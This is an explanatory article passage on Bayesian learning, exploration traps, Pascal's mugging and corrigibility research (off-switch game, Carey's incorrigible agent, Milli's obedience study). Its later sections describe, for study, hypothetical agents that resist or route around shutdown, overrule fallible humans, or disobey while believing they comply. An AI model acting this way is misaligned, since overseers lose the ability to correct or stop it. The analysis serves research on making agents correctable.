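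The main step is to construct a single strategy ζ that serves as each player's forecast of an unknown opponent. This forecast contains a grain of truth, meaning that for every strategy in the class, there is a positive constant w such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least w times the probability that strategy gives it, whatever the player observes along the way.

The weights of a simplicity prior add up to less than 1, and no program can calculate exactly how much is missing, so an ordinary weighted average of the strategies is not enough. The program for ζ therefore queries the oracle for the probability that ζ itself, once completed, assigned to the history so far, and uses the answer to turn the weighted sums into forecasts of the next action. The oracle then fills in any probability still missing.

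If all players forecast their opponents with ζ and play the resulting best responses, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, so in any computable repeated game, play eventually comes close to an approximate equilibrium with probability one. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing at random, showing heads about half the time. They randomize even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, because that response is typically not in the class. The class instead contains the version that lets the oracle break ties.

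This is also how the solution avoids Nachbar's theorem, which requires every randomising strategy in the set to have a deterministic counterpart. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy without one. In round t, it queries the oracle for the action that the t-th program on the list is more likely to take, and takes the other. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so each one eventually chooses an action that this strategy would never choose.

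Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes payoffs vary over a continuous range. Almost all numbers in such a range are uncomputable, and the new result covers only computable payoffs. The oracle can also vary how it completes programs that never finish, and this can shift the players' forecasts enough to make two actions worth exactly the same.

All of this depends on every player consulting the same oracle. Many oracles satisfy the rules, and a strategy computed with one may be outside the class defined by another. The shared oracle therefore provides much of the coordination that Nachbar said players would need before the first round. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

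### Unknown games

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that players will reach an equilibrium when they must also learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues give an example based on matching pennies. One player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could win all of them by responding to the pattern. But each player's prior assigns a very high probability to getting a payoff of zero forever if it departs from its current routine. Neither tries anything else, so they never reach an equilibrium, even though both have a grain of truth.

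The result for unknown games therefore uses agents that explore through Thompson sampling, regularly drawing a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting on it for a while. These agents may start without knowing that other players exist. Wyeth and colleagues show that in any computable game, repeated or not, the probability that each agent is playing nearly a best response tends to 1. The agents don't learn how others would react in situations they haven't encountered, so they may respond badly if one arises.

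### Limit-computable strategies

The strategies in both results are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer but cannot compute when a guess has become accurate. By contrast, a program that calculates π to ten decimal places can verify that those digits are correct and then stop.

Leike and colleagues describe a program that approximates a reflective oracle. It numbers all possible questions and builds a table of answers. At stage k, the table covers the first k questions, and each answer is a probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The program runs the machines in those questions for k steps each to check that the table is consistent so far. If it can't extend the table consistently, it changes earlier answers. It revises each answer only finitely often, so the table eventually settles.

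No real agent could use this program to play a game. When the agent has to move, the answer it needs may still be wrong, and the agent could not tell this from the table. Faster hardware would not fix this, because no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. The search is also enormous, with about 10³⁰ possible tables at stage 10, each covering only ten questions.

### Agents that predict themselves

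In most of these results, a player predicts everyone's moves except its own. Wyeth and colleagues also consider an agent that predicts its own future moves instead of planning them, and show that its strategy can belong to the class it uses for those predictions.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a fuller theory of such agents. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and gives probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its observations. An agent has a grain of truth if it gives the true universe positive weight. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a class of hypotheses that covers all computable universes and those in which several such agents predict one another.

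An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of the same AI play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. Defecting has a higher payoff whatever the other copy does, so a standard player defects. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability s values cooperation at 3s and defection at s + 5(1 − s). It cooperates if s is more than 5/7 (about 71%).

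The simplicity prior favours this expectation, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior, an agent's own behaviour always carries some information about its environment.

With a grain of truth, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is approximately a best response given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agents never take. For example, if two agents always cooperate because each thinks the other would match its defection, neither observes what would happen if it defected, so experience can't correct that belief if it is wrong.

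### The size of the grain and the time learning takes

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires a positive grain but sets no minimum size for it, and it gives no time by which play will be close to equilibrium. The usual bound on log loss gives a partial answer, since a grain of size w limits the player's total extra loss to log₂(1/w) bits.

This also limits how often the player can be badly wrong. In a game with two actions, the player loses at least 0.029 bits on average whenever its forecast is off by at least ten percentage points, about the same as from treating the 60% coin as fair. With a grain of one in a million, this can happen in at most about 690 rounds on average. Those rounds can come late, because an opponent can behave predictably for a million rounds and then do something that only its true strategy predicted.

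With a simplicity prior over all programs, the grain can be far smaller than one in a million. If the shortest description of the opponent's strategy is a two-kilobyte program, its prior is 2⁻¹⁶³⁸⁴, or about one in 10⁴⁹³², and the limit on badly wrong forecasts rises to about 570,000 rounds. If the opponent's moves look like fair coin tosses to every simpler hypothesis, each round provides at most one bit of evidence for the true strategy, so the player needs roughly 16,000 rounds to identify it. Forecasts may improve much sooner if a simpler program behaves like the opponent most of the time.

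A delay this long could mean that the eventual equilibrium hardly affects the player's total payoff. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, the first 44 rounds carry 99% of the total weight.

The support agent is unlikely to see more than a few dozen objections from any one manager. A prior spread over every possible program would contain a grain of truth if the manager's behaviour is computable, but the agent would probably never learn enough to benefit from it. Its developer would do better to give substantial weight to a few plausible models of how managers learn, such as a model in which the manager checks more tickets after finding a bad one, and spread a smaller share over all the other programs.

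## Why a positive probability can fail an agent that acts

A forecaster watching a coin sees every toss whatever it believes, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so its beliefs partly determine what evidence it gets. It can give the true hypothesis a positive probability and still never discover that it is true, because every action that would reveal this looks too dangerous. The two players who repeated their routines forever in an unknown game were stuck in this way.

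Reserving a small probability for unlikely hypotheses barely worsens a forecaster's predictions. But an agent weighs probabilities by rewards when it chooses an action, so a small probability can have too little influence on its choices or, if the stakes are large enough, far too much.

### The dogmatic prior

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It gives positive probability to every environment a computer program could produce and updates by Bayes' rule. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less. No program can compute its choices exactly, but it follows Cromwell's rule about as fully as any agent could.

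Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the wrong prior can nevertheless tie AIXI to almost any behaviour. They construct this prior as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary prior over all computable environments, and call its overall forecast ξ.
2. Choose any computable policy π, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history. It can be as foolish as "do nothing".
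3. Add an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure.
4. Weight ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to δ, where δ is a small positive number.

Leike and Hutter call the result a dogmatic prior. If δ is 1%, the agent starts out about 99% sure that deviating from π would ruin it. Every other environment keeps a positive probability, about a hundredth of what it had before.

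While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. The factor between them is therefore 1, so each observation supplies zero bits of evidence against ν, and the agent is still 99% sure of ν after a million steps.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and scales the expected total to the same range. For any computable π and any positive δ, there is a prior of this kind under which π's recommended action is the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed π so far and the expected value of continuing under ξ is above δ. Continuing is then worth more than δ under the whole prior, because ν and ξ agree about its value. Departing is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Since ξ has a probability of δ/(1 + δ), departing is worth less than δ overall. If δ is 1%, for example, the agent will keep following π indefinitely even if that earns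 only 2% of the highest possible reward.

The agent forecasts the results of its own policy as well as it would have without ν. But in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

### A bandit with an untried arm

An agent with only two hypotheses can fall into the same trap. Suppose a gambling machine has two arms. Arm A pays $1 in 30% of rounds, and the agent knows this. Arm B pays $1 in 90% of rounds, but the agent gives this only a 1% probability. It gives the other 99% to the hypothesis that pulling B even once will stop both arms from ever paying again.

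Arm A is worth 30 cents a round under both hypotheses. The agent expects only 1% of 90 cents, or 0.9 cents, from arm B. It therefore pulls A, learns nothing about B, and faces the same choice with the same probabilities in the next round. If B does pay an average of 90 cents, the agent loses an average of 60 cents a round for as long as it plays. A forecaster with the same prior who watched somebody else pull B would learn the truth at the first payout.

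The agent would try B only if it gave the true hypothesis a probability of more than 1/3, since 1/3 of 90 cents is 30 cents. Being more patient wouldn't help, because both the feared loss and the possible gain last forever. If the agent instead feared only that B never pays, a test would cost it one round's winnings from A, and a 1% chance that B is the better arm would justify the test with 55 or more rounds left.

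Leike and Hutter regard dogmatic priors as unnatural, though they note that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. But an agent can stop exploring even if nobody chose its prior to trap it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two buttons. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns 50% probability to the second button never giving a reward and spreads the rest over the possible starting times. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before.

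At the start, the second button has a 25% chance of already working, so trying it is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe button. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never work rises to about 99%. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46. The agent learns nothing about the second button by pressing the safe one, so it never tries again, even if the second button starts working at step 101.

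Agents that predict their own actions may be even easier to trap. Meulemans and colleagues point out that such an agent can treat its own departure from a policy as evidence that it is in a low-reward universe.

### Thompson sampling and forced exploration

An agent can escape these traps by sometimes acting on a hypothesis it thinks unlikely. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, does this by drawing a hypothesis at random from the posterior. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version in which the agent follows the best policy for that hypothesis long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward it was planning for, then draws again.

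On the two-armed machine, each draw has a 1% chance of picking the hypothesis that B is the better arm, so the agent tries B after about 100 draws on average. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before and the agent acts on each draw for 44 rounds, the wait averages about 4,400 rounds. Cutting the prior from 1% to one in a million would only triple the evidence a forecaster needs, but it would make this agent wait ten thousand times as long, or about 44 million rounds.

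Leike and colleagues prove that if the true environment has positive prior probability, the expected gap between the value of Thompson sampling and the best value still achievable shrinks to zero, though they can't say how fast. If the environment also lets an agent recover from its mistakes, the agent's average regret per round shrinks to zero too.

Thompson sampling can give up much more reward than ordinary Bayesian choice. In one example, adapted here to 101 arms, the first arm always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the other hundred gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one. A Bayesian agent pulls the first arm every time and gives up a total of 1 over a hundred rounds. An agent using Thompson sampling never pulls the first arm, because that arm is not the best under any single hypothesis. It searches the others instead and gives up about 50.

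Other methods force the agent to explore. The simplest takes a random action with a small probability, but this can miss opportunities that are rare or that need a long sequence of correct actions. BayesExp, an agent from Tor Lattimore's doctoral thesis, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold falls over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, whose probability of exploring rises with how much it expects to learn. If Inq looks only a bounded distance ahead, then in any computable environment its performance approaches the best still achievable.

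### Irreversible mistakes

Suppose that arm B really does stop the machine from paying. Each draw in Thompson sampling still has a 1% chance of selecting the other hypothesis, so the agent will eventually pull B and lose all future payouts. The same 1% chance is what would let the agent correct its belief if B were harmless.

Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. Suppose an agent's performance is guaranteed to approach the best still achievable in every computable environment, and its true environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever. Then, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent must try every computable course of action again and again. For any course of action it gave up, there is a computable environment that matches everything so far but gives maximal reward forever if the agent tries it once more, and the agent can't ignore that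 environment because the guarantee covers it.

An agent that tries everything will eventually be destroyed or become incapacitated, which is Cohen and colleagues' term for losing the ability to reach any situation that could destroy it. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. Neither outcome violates the guarantee, because the guarantee compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position, and once the agent is in a trap, every action is equally bad and therefore optimal.

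A better exploration rule cannot remove this problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen shows which is which. Whatever rule the agent uses, at least one of the two possible arrangements gives it at least a 50% chance of choosing the low-reward action.

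The agent has to get the missing information from outside. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by deferring to a mentor, who chooses its actions for a while. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. The mentor doesn't need to be an expert, but people must be able to trust it to avoid disasters. Mentee's priors must also assign positive probability to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy.

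Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen. They prove that its average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both fall to zero over time, even with infinitely many possible situations and irreversible mistakes. The proof assumes that lessons carry over between similar situations. The agent learns more slowly when a situation takes more numbers to describe. Ignoring constants, cutting the bound on the average shortfall tenfold takes about 10⁴ steps if one number describes a situation and about 10²² if it takes ten.

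Asking for help works in these designs because a fixed rule makes the agent ask. If the customer-support agent could choose whether to ask, a dogmatic prior could stop it. For instance, it might be nearly certain that the company permanently shuts down any agent that passes a ticket to a manager. It would then never pass one on, so it would never learn that the company doesn't do this.

### Actions that training stops sampling

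A similar problem arises when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. In a common method, the model writes several answers to each question, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Training can't directly reward an answer that the model never writes. If the model writes eight answers each time it gets a question, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand will appear in fewer than 1% of those sets of eight. Making the successful answers more probable also tends to make the others less probable, since the probabilities add up to 1.

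Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model normally gives every possible answer some positive probability, but many correct answers are too improbable to turn up in any realistic number of attempts. They compared models before and after training, with hundreds or thousands of attempts per question. One trained model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. These are probabilities of producing an answer rather than degrees of belief, and training doesn't follow Bayes' rule, but an answer the model almost never produces resembles a hypothesis with a near-zero prior.

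In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) found where a model loses this variety. They used puzzles in which the model must make a target number from three or four given numbers, because a program can list every solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of training, a small model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%. But the share of all valid solutions it found in 320 attempts per puzzle fell from 34% to 11%, and the share of puzzles it solved with 256 attempts fell from 60% to 39%.

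The model could still carry out many of the solutions it had stopped finding. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation for approaches it rarely started, its success rate with those approaches rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. They attribute the loss to a feedback loop in which an opening that does slightly worse early in training gets sampled less and so receives less training. They partly remedied it by blending some of the model's final weights with those from step 50, which raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering the model's single-attempt success rate.

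Developers often watch for this loss by measuring entropy, which falls as a model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next words. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited bonus for entropy to the training signal. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) lists other methods, including looser limits on how far one update can raise an answer's probability and training only on the words the model is least certain about.

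More randomness is not always useful. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on models of two sizes and found that entropy did not predict accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the larger model still solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems. Entropy was also higher in wrong answers than in right ones, so a method that preserves it may mostly preserve mistakes. Every trained model in which Yu and colleagues could measure the variety of correct strategies had lost some of it. The placement of spare probability matters as well as the amount, as it does with a contaminant in a prior.

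Training doesn't always narrow what a model can do. *KARL* (2026) reports that its trained search agent did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that, on tasks with many steps, trained models still outperform the originals as the number of attempts grows. Sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal a loss, since some of the reversals Wu and colleagues found appeared only after hundreds. But the results on long tasks held for several training methods and models, so the loss probably depends on the task and the training method.

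### Pascal's mugging

A hypothesis with a tiny probability can also have too much influence. In the two-armed machine, the agent avoided B only if it gave the feared disaster a probability above 2/3, because the worst the disaster could do was stop the payouts. If pulling B might instead cost the agent $600,000 in every later round, a probability of one in a million would be enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the general problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magical powers to kill 10³⁰ people if he doesn't get it. If the victim gives this threat a probability of one in 10²⁰, refusing causes 10¹⁰ expected deaths, more than the world's population, so an agent that minimises expected deaths pays. The mugger can name a larger number if the victim is more sceptical.

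A prior that favours simple hypotheses doesn't prevent this, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Suppose naming 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ adds 300 bits to the description of the threat. The prior then falls by a factor of about 10⁹⁰, which is far smaller than the factor by which the stakes grow. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that, for a broad class of unbounded utility functions, expected utility under a prior of this kind is undefined. Paying could also cause a disaster, but that possibility would cancel out the threat only if the two balanced almost exactly, because the stakes magnify any difference between them.

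Reserving probability for unlikely hypotheses can make an agent easier to manipulate with threats. Anyone who can write to the support agent can make a threat, and if the agent assigns every threat a probability of at least one in a billion, any threat more than a billion times as important as the current ticket outweighs it. This remains true no matter how many earlier threats were empty.

The simplest defence is to bound utility, as AIXI does by keeping rewards between 0 and 1. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a million can then change an action's expected value by at most a millionth of the full range. This may still be too much. If a ticket is worth a billionth of the range, a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome matters as much as a thousand tickets. Bounding utility also makes the agent almost indifferent to further gains or losses near the limits. If 10 billion deaths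 are already close to the worst possible outcome, the agent will risk or sacrifice almost nothing to prevent another 10 billion.

Another defence is to ignore small probabilities when making decisions. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero. But an agent that ignores a 1 in 20,000 risk of disaster and takes it 20,000 times has a 63% chance of disaster. Which risks the agent ignores also depends on how it divides up the possibilities, because a large risk can be split into many small ones that each fall below the threshold.

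If the agent ignores small probabilities only in its decisions, it can still learn. A hypothesis at one in a million needs about 6.6 bits of evidence to reach Buffon's threshold. An agent that gets this evidence whatever it does will eventually start acting on the hypothesis. But if it can get the evidence only by acting on the hypothesis, it is stuck, as it was with arm B.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any general answer has a drawback. Suppose an agent starts with a guaranteed prize and is offered a series of gambles, each with 99.9% of the previous one's chance of winning but a vastly larger prize. If the agent judges each step an improvement, then after 10,000 steps it prefers a chance of about 1 in 22,000 to the guaranteed prize, and more steps can make the chance as small as one likes. To avoid this, the agent must either refuse an enormous increase in the prize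 at some step because of a tiny increase in risk, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A developer can instead limit which hypotheses share the reserved probability. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty for hypotheses in which one person controls the fate of very many others, since few people can be in that position. If a threat to N people gets a probability of at most 1/N, its expected toll is at most one person, however large N is. The expected tolls of many such threats can still add up without limit unless the probabilities fall faster than 1/N. The penalty also makes true claims harder to believe. A warning about 10 billion people needs 33 more bits of evidence than a warning about one person to become equally probable. For the largest numbers, no realistic amount of evidence would be enough, which is the problem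 the reserve was supposed to solve.

The developer could also reserve probability only for a short list of hypotheses with moderate stakes, such as particular faults in the reward function. The support agent could then give the mugger's threat no weight. But if neither the list nor the agent's base prior covered dangerous products, the agent would also give no weight to a customer's true report that the company's batteries were catching fire.

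## The hypothesis that the reward function is wrong

An agent has a reason to accept correction only if it thinks the correction might improve on what it would otherwise do. Researchers have studied when this holds in small games where a human can stop an agent or give it orders. These games are far simpler than any real workplace, but researchers can use them to calculate how uncertain an agent must be about its own goal to have a reason to accept correction.

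### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, considered an agent that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values. The agent has an action in mind that is worth U to the human, and U may be positive or negative. It can do one of three things:

- act at once, which gives the human U
- switch itself off, which gives 0
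- propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it (U) or switches the agent off (0)

A rational human allows the action only if U is at least zero. Waiting then gives U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so it is never worse than the other two options. If the agent assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U, waiting is strictly best.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of agreeing, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

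Asking is useful only because Alice might not want the hotel, so an assistant that has ruled this out gains nothing by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent certain of the human's preferences is willing to wait only if the human never makes a mistake. The customer-support agent is sure its reward function is right, so it can only lose by letting a fallible manager overrule it.

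Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a designer who makes the agent less sure of the human's preferences than its evidence justifies. This agent deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior.

### Humans who make mistakes

An agent has less reason to defer to a human who can be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain of what it should do and the child is a poor judge, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

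Neth shows that even a low rate of human error can stop an agent from deferring. Suppose the assistant thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so it is 90% sure that she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if she never errs. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

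A short formula gives this limit. Let μ be the average value of acting at once, and let G be the average gain from deferring to a human who never errs. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability η, deferring keeps only (1 − η)G of that gain and loses η(μ + G) through mistaken refusals. Deferring is therefore worthwhile if

η < G / (μ + 2G)

For the hotel, μ is 40 and G is 0.5, which gives 0.5/41, or 1.2%. The next table applies the formula to an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1.

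| Standard deviation of the agent's belief | Gain from deferring to a human who never errs | Highest error rate at which deferring is worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.0042 | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 0.0000018 | 0.00018% |

Each time the agent's uncertainty halves, the human error rate it can tolerate falls faster than before. The agent in the last row obeys Cromwell's rule, because it still gives a positive probability to its action being harmful, but it would overrule any human who made more than about one mistake in 560,000 answers.

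Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice from listening to her answer and then choosing freely. Listening never hurts the assistant. But at an error rate of 2%, a refusal leaves a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel after all. The assistant thinks a good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5, so it books despite her refusal.

Neth concludes that the off-switch game doesn't remove the problem it was meant to solve. It was appealing because developers would not have to write a correct reward function. The agent would learn the human's preferences and defer in the meantime. But if humans can mislead the agent, whether it defers depends on its prior over those preferences, and a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write.

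Deference is also fragile in other ways. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on agents that learn a human's goal by interacting with them, extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the agent two possible actions. If the human responds to the first proposal by telling the agent to shut down, the agent learns that the first action is bad. But the second might still be good, and 99 rounds remain, so the agent stays on and proposes it. Letting the human also answer "wait" fixes this. If the human then chooses "shut down" over "wait", the agent can infer that the other action isn't worth proposing either.

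The fix assumes that the human can judge the agent's proposals correctly, which is hard when a proposal is a long plan with many branches. The agent could ask about one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be nearly useless. In most of the essay's cases, agents that disobey will pause or look for more information rather than go ahead with the rejected plan.

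### An agent with a sign error

In all these examples, the agent's beliefs about the human's preferences include the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied what happens when a programming error excludes it. In Carey's first game, the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one whose value depends on the human's preferences. A number θ, known only to the human, represents those preferences and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases the agent has a faulty reward function in which one plus sign should be a minus.

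| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, correct function | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, faulty function | 2 | 54 |

The human tells the agent which action to take, and the agent treats the order as evidence about θ. An agent with the correct function takes the safe action when ordered to, because the order makes it nearly certain that θ is 1. An agent with the faulty function thinks the risky action is better for either value of θ, so no order can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the function is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The human can never gain more than 2, so no strategy has a positive expected value for them.

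Carey then added a shutdown button that the human can use after the agent has started on the risky action. The button made no difference, because the faulty agent treated the shutdown order as more evidence about θ and carried on. Hard-coding the agent to shut down when ordered did help. The human can then order the safe action first, and order a shutdown if the agent disobeys. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an expected value of 0.9.

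This protection disappears if the agent can go around the point where the button works. The faulty agent expects that stopping there would risk an unwanted shutdown, so it takes the detour. Carey tried two changes to the reward function to prevent this:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the working agent shut down too, so the human gets nothing.
- A reward for shutting down equal to what the agent expects from carrying on makes it indifferent to the button. It then accepts shutdown if the detour costs anything at all, but takes the detour if that brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts from the button.

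### How large a reserve Carey's agent would need

The faulty agent ignores orders because it gives the correct reward function a probability of zero. Suppose its developer had instead reserved a probability ε for the correct function. Carey's agents assume that a human gives the best order except for a small chance η of giving a random one. Set η to 1%, the upper end of Carey's range. With two actions, a random order is wrong half the time, so 0.5% of orders are wrong.

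When the human orders the safe action, the agent can reason as follows:

1. If the faulty function is right, the risky action is best whatever θ is. The human would order the safe action only by mistake, which has a probability of 0.5%.
2. If the correct function is right, the human orders the safe action with probability 99.5% when θ is 1 and 0.5% when θ is 0. The average is 50%.
3. The order is therefore 100 times as probable if the correct function is right, which is 6.6 bits of evidence for it.
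4. If the correct function is right, the order also makes θ = 1 almost certain. The risky action is then worth −49.74 on average, or 50.74 less than the safe one.
5. If the faulty function is right, the order reveals nothing about θ. The risky action is then worth 28 on average, or 27 more than the safe one.
6. The agent should obey if the posterior odds on the correct function are greater than 27/50.74, or 0.532. This is a probability of about 35%.
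7. The order multiplied the odds by 100, so the prior odds must be greater than 0.00532, which means that ε must be greater than about 0.53%.

A reserve of 1% is enough, but 0.1% is not. The agent obeys before it thinks the correct function is the more likely one, because disobeying when that function is right would lose nearly twice as much as obeying when it is wrong.

For any η, the agent obeys if

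ε/(1 − ε) > 27η/(51 − 26η)

| Chance of a random order, η | How strongly the order favours the correct function | Smallest reserve that makes the agent obey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 26% |
| 10% | 10 to 1 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 100 to 1 | 0.53% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 to 1 | 0.053% |

The required reserve is roughly proportional to η when η is small. A developer can therefore make an agent easier to correct either by reserving more probability for the hypothesis that the reward function is wrong or by giving the agent good reason to trust its supervisors.

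If the human can repeat the order before the agent acts, and random orders are independent, two orders to take the safe action favour the correct function by almost 20,000 to 1. A reserve of about one in 37,000 would then be enough.

The developer doesn't know which agents are faulty, so the working agents also need a reserve for the faulty function. This reserve does no harm here, because an order to take the safe action makes them more confident in the function they already have. If the human orders the safe action every time, the expected value of the first game is −1.5 without a reserve and 1 with a large enough reserve.

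### Errors that the reserve doesn't cover

The calculation assumed that the developer had reserved probability for the correct reward function. Suppose the developer had instead reserved it for another incorrect function, in which the risky action is worth 2 + 30θ. A human with those preferences would also order the safe action only by mistake. The order would then be equally probable under both functions, and the agent would not obey it however much probability the developer had reserved.

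The reserved function can be inexact, but it must predict the order and assign a large loss to disobedience. If it gave the risky action a value of −3 instead of −50 when θ is 1, the order would still favour the reserved function by 100 to 1. But the loss from disobeying would be only about 4, so the agent would need a reserve of 6.4% instead of 0.53%. An agent that considers the right kind of error but greatly underestimates the harm is therefore much harder to correct.

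The reserve also has to last until the agent needs it. Like any plain reserve, it shrinks over a long run of evidence that fits the faulty reward function.

Some errors lie outside the reward function. Carey describes an agent that represents two actions, one good and one bad, as the single action "a", and does the bad one whenever it decides to do "a". When the human repeatedly orders the good action, the agent records an order to do "a", does the bad action, and believes it has obeyed. It therefore sees no evidence against its reward function. Reserving probability for other reward functions wouldn't help, because none of them can give different values to actions that the agent can't tell apart. If the good action were shutting down, the agent would disobey every order to shut down while believing it had complied.

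### Missing and extra features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tested how an agent behaves when its list of what the human might care about is too short or too long. In the simulations, each action has a set of numerical features, and the human's reward is a weighted sum of them. The human knows the weights and orders an action each round, but sometimes makes a mistake. The agent estimates the weights from the orders and takes the action that its estimate favours, even if the human ordered another.

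An agent with the correct model does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and better if the human makes mistakes. As it learns the weights of the reward function, it comes to obey only the orders that are right.

The researchers then gave the agent the wrong number of features. Agents with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than they would have by following every order. Agents with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and still eventually did as well as possible.

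Milli and colleagues give an example that helps explain the disobedience. Suppose three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The middle action is never the single best one, whatever the weights, so an agent that considers only these features will never follow an order to take it. The support agent could have the same trouble if its model included only how quickly it closes a ticket and how much the reply costs. A manager's order to keep a ticket open and write a longer reply would look like a mistake under any sensible weights, because the model leaves out whether the customer's problem is solved. If the model included that feature along with an irrelevant one, such as the day of the week, the agent could follow the order, though it might at first give the wrong reason for it.

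Milli and colleagues suggest mixing the agent's own policy with plain obedience, which they call policy mixing. The agent follows orders without question with some probability, and this probability shrinks to zero over time. In one version, the agent obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds and uses those rounds to check its model:

1. It obeys the first ten orders.
2. For each one, it calculates whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence about the weights.
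3. If it would have done so almost every time, it starts acting on its own estimate. Otherwise it concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying.

The check depends on how the agent estimates the weights. These agents chose the weights that made the orders most probable, without using a prior. An agent with the right features can easily find weights that explain a single order, so it should agree with nearly every order it considers alone. Frequent disagreement suggests that a feature is missing. In the simulations, the check improved the results of agents with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

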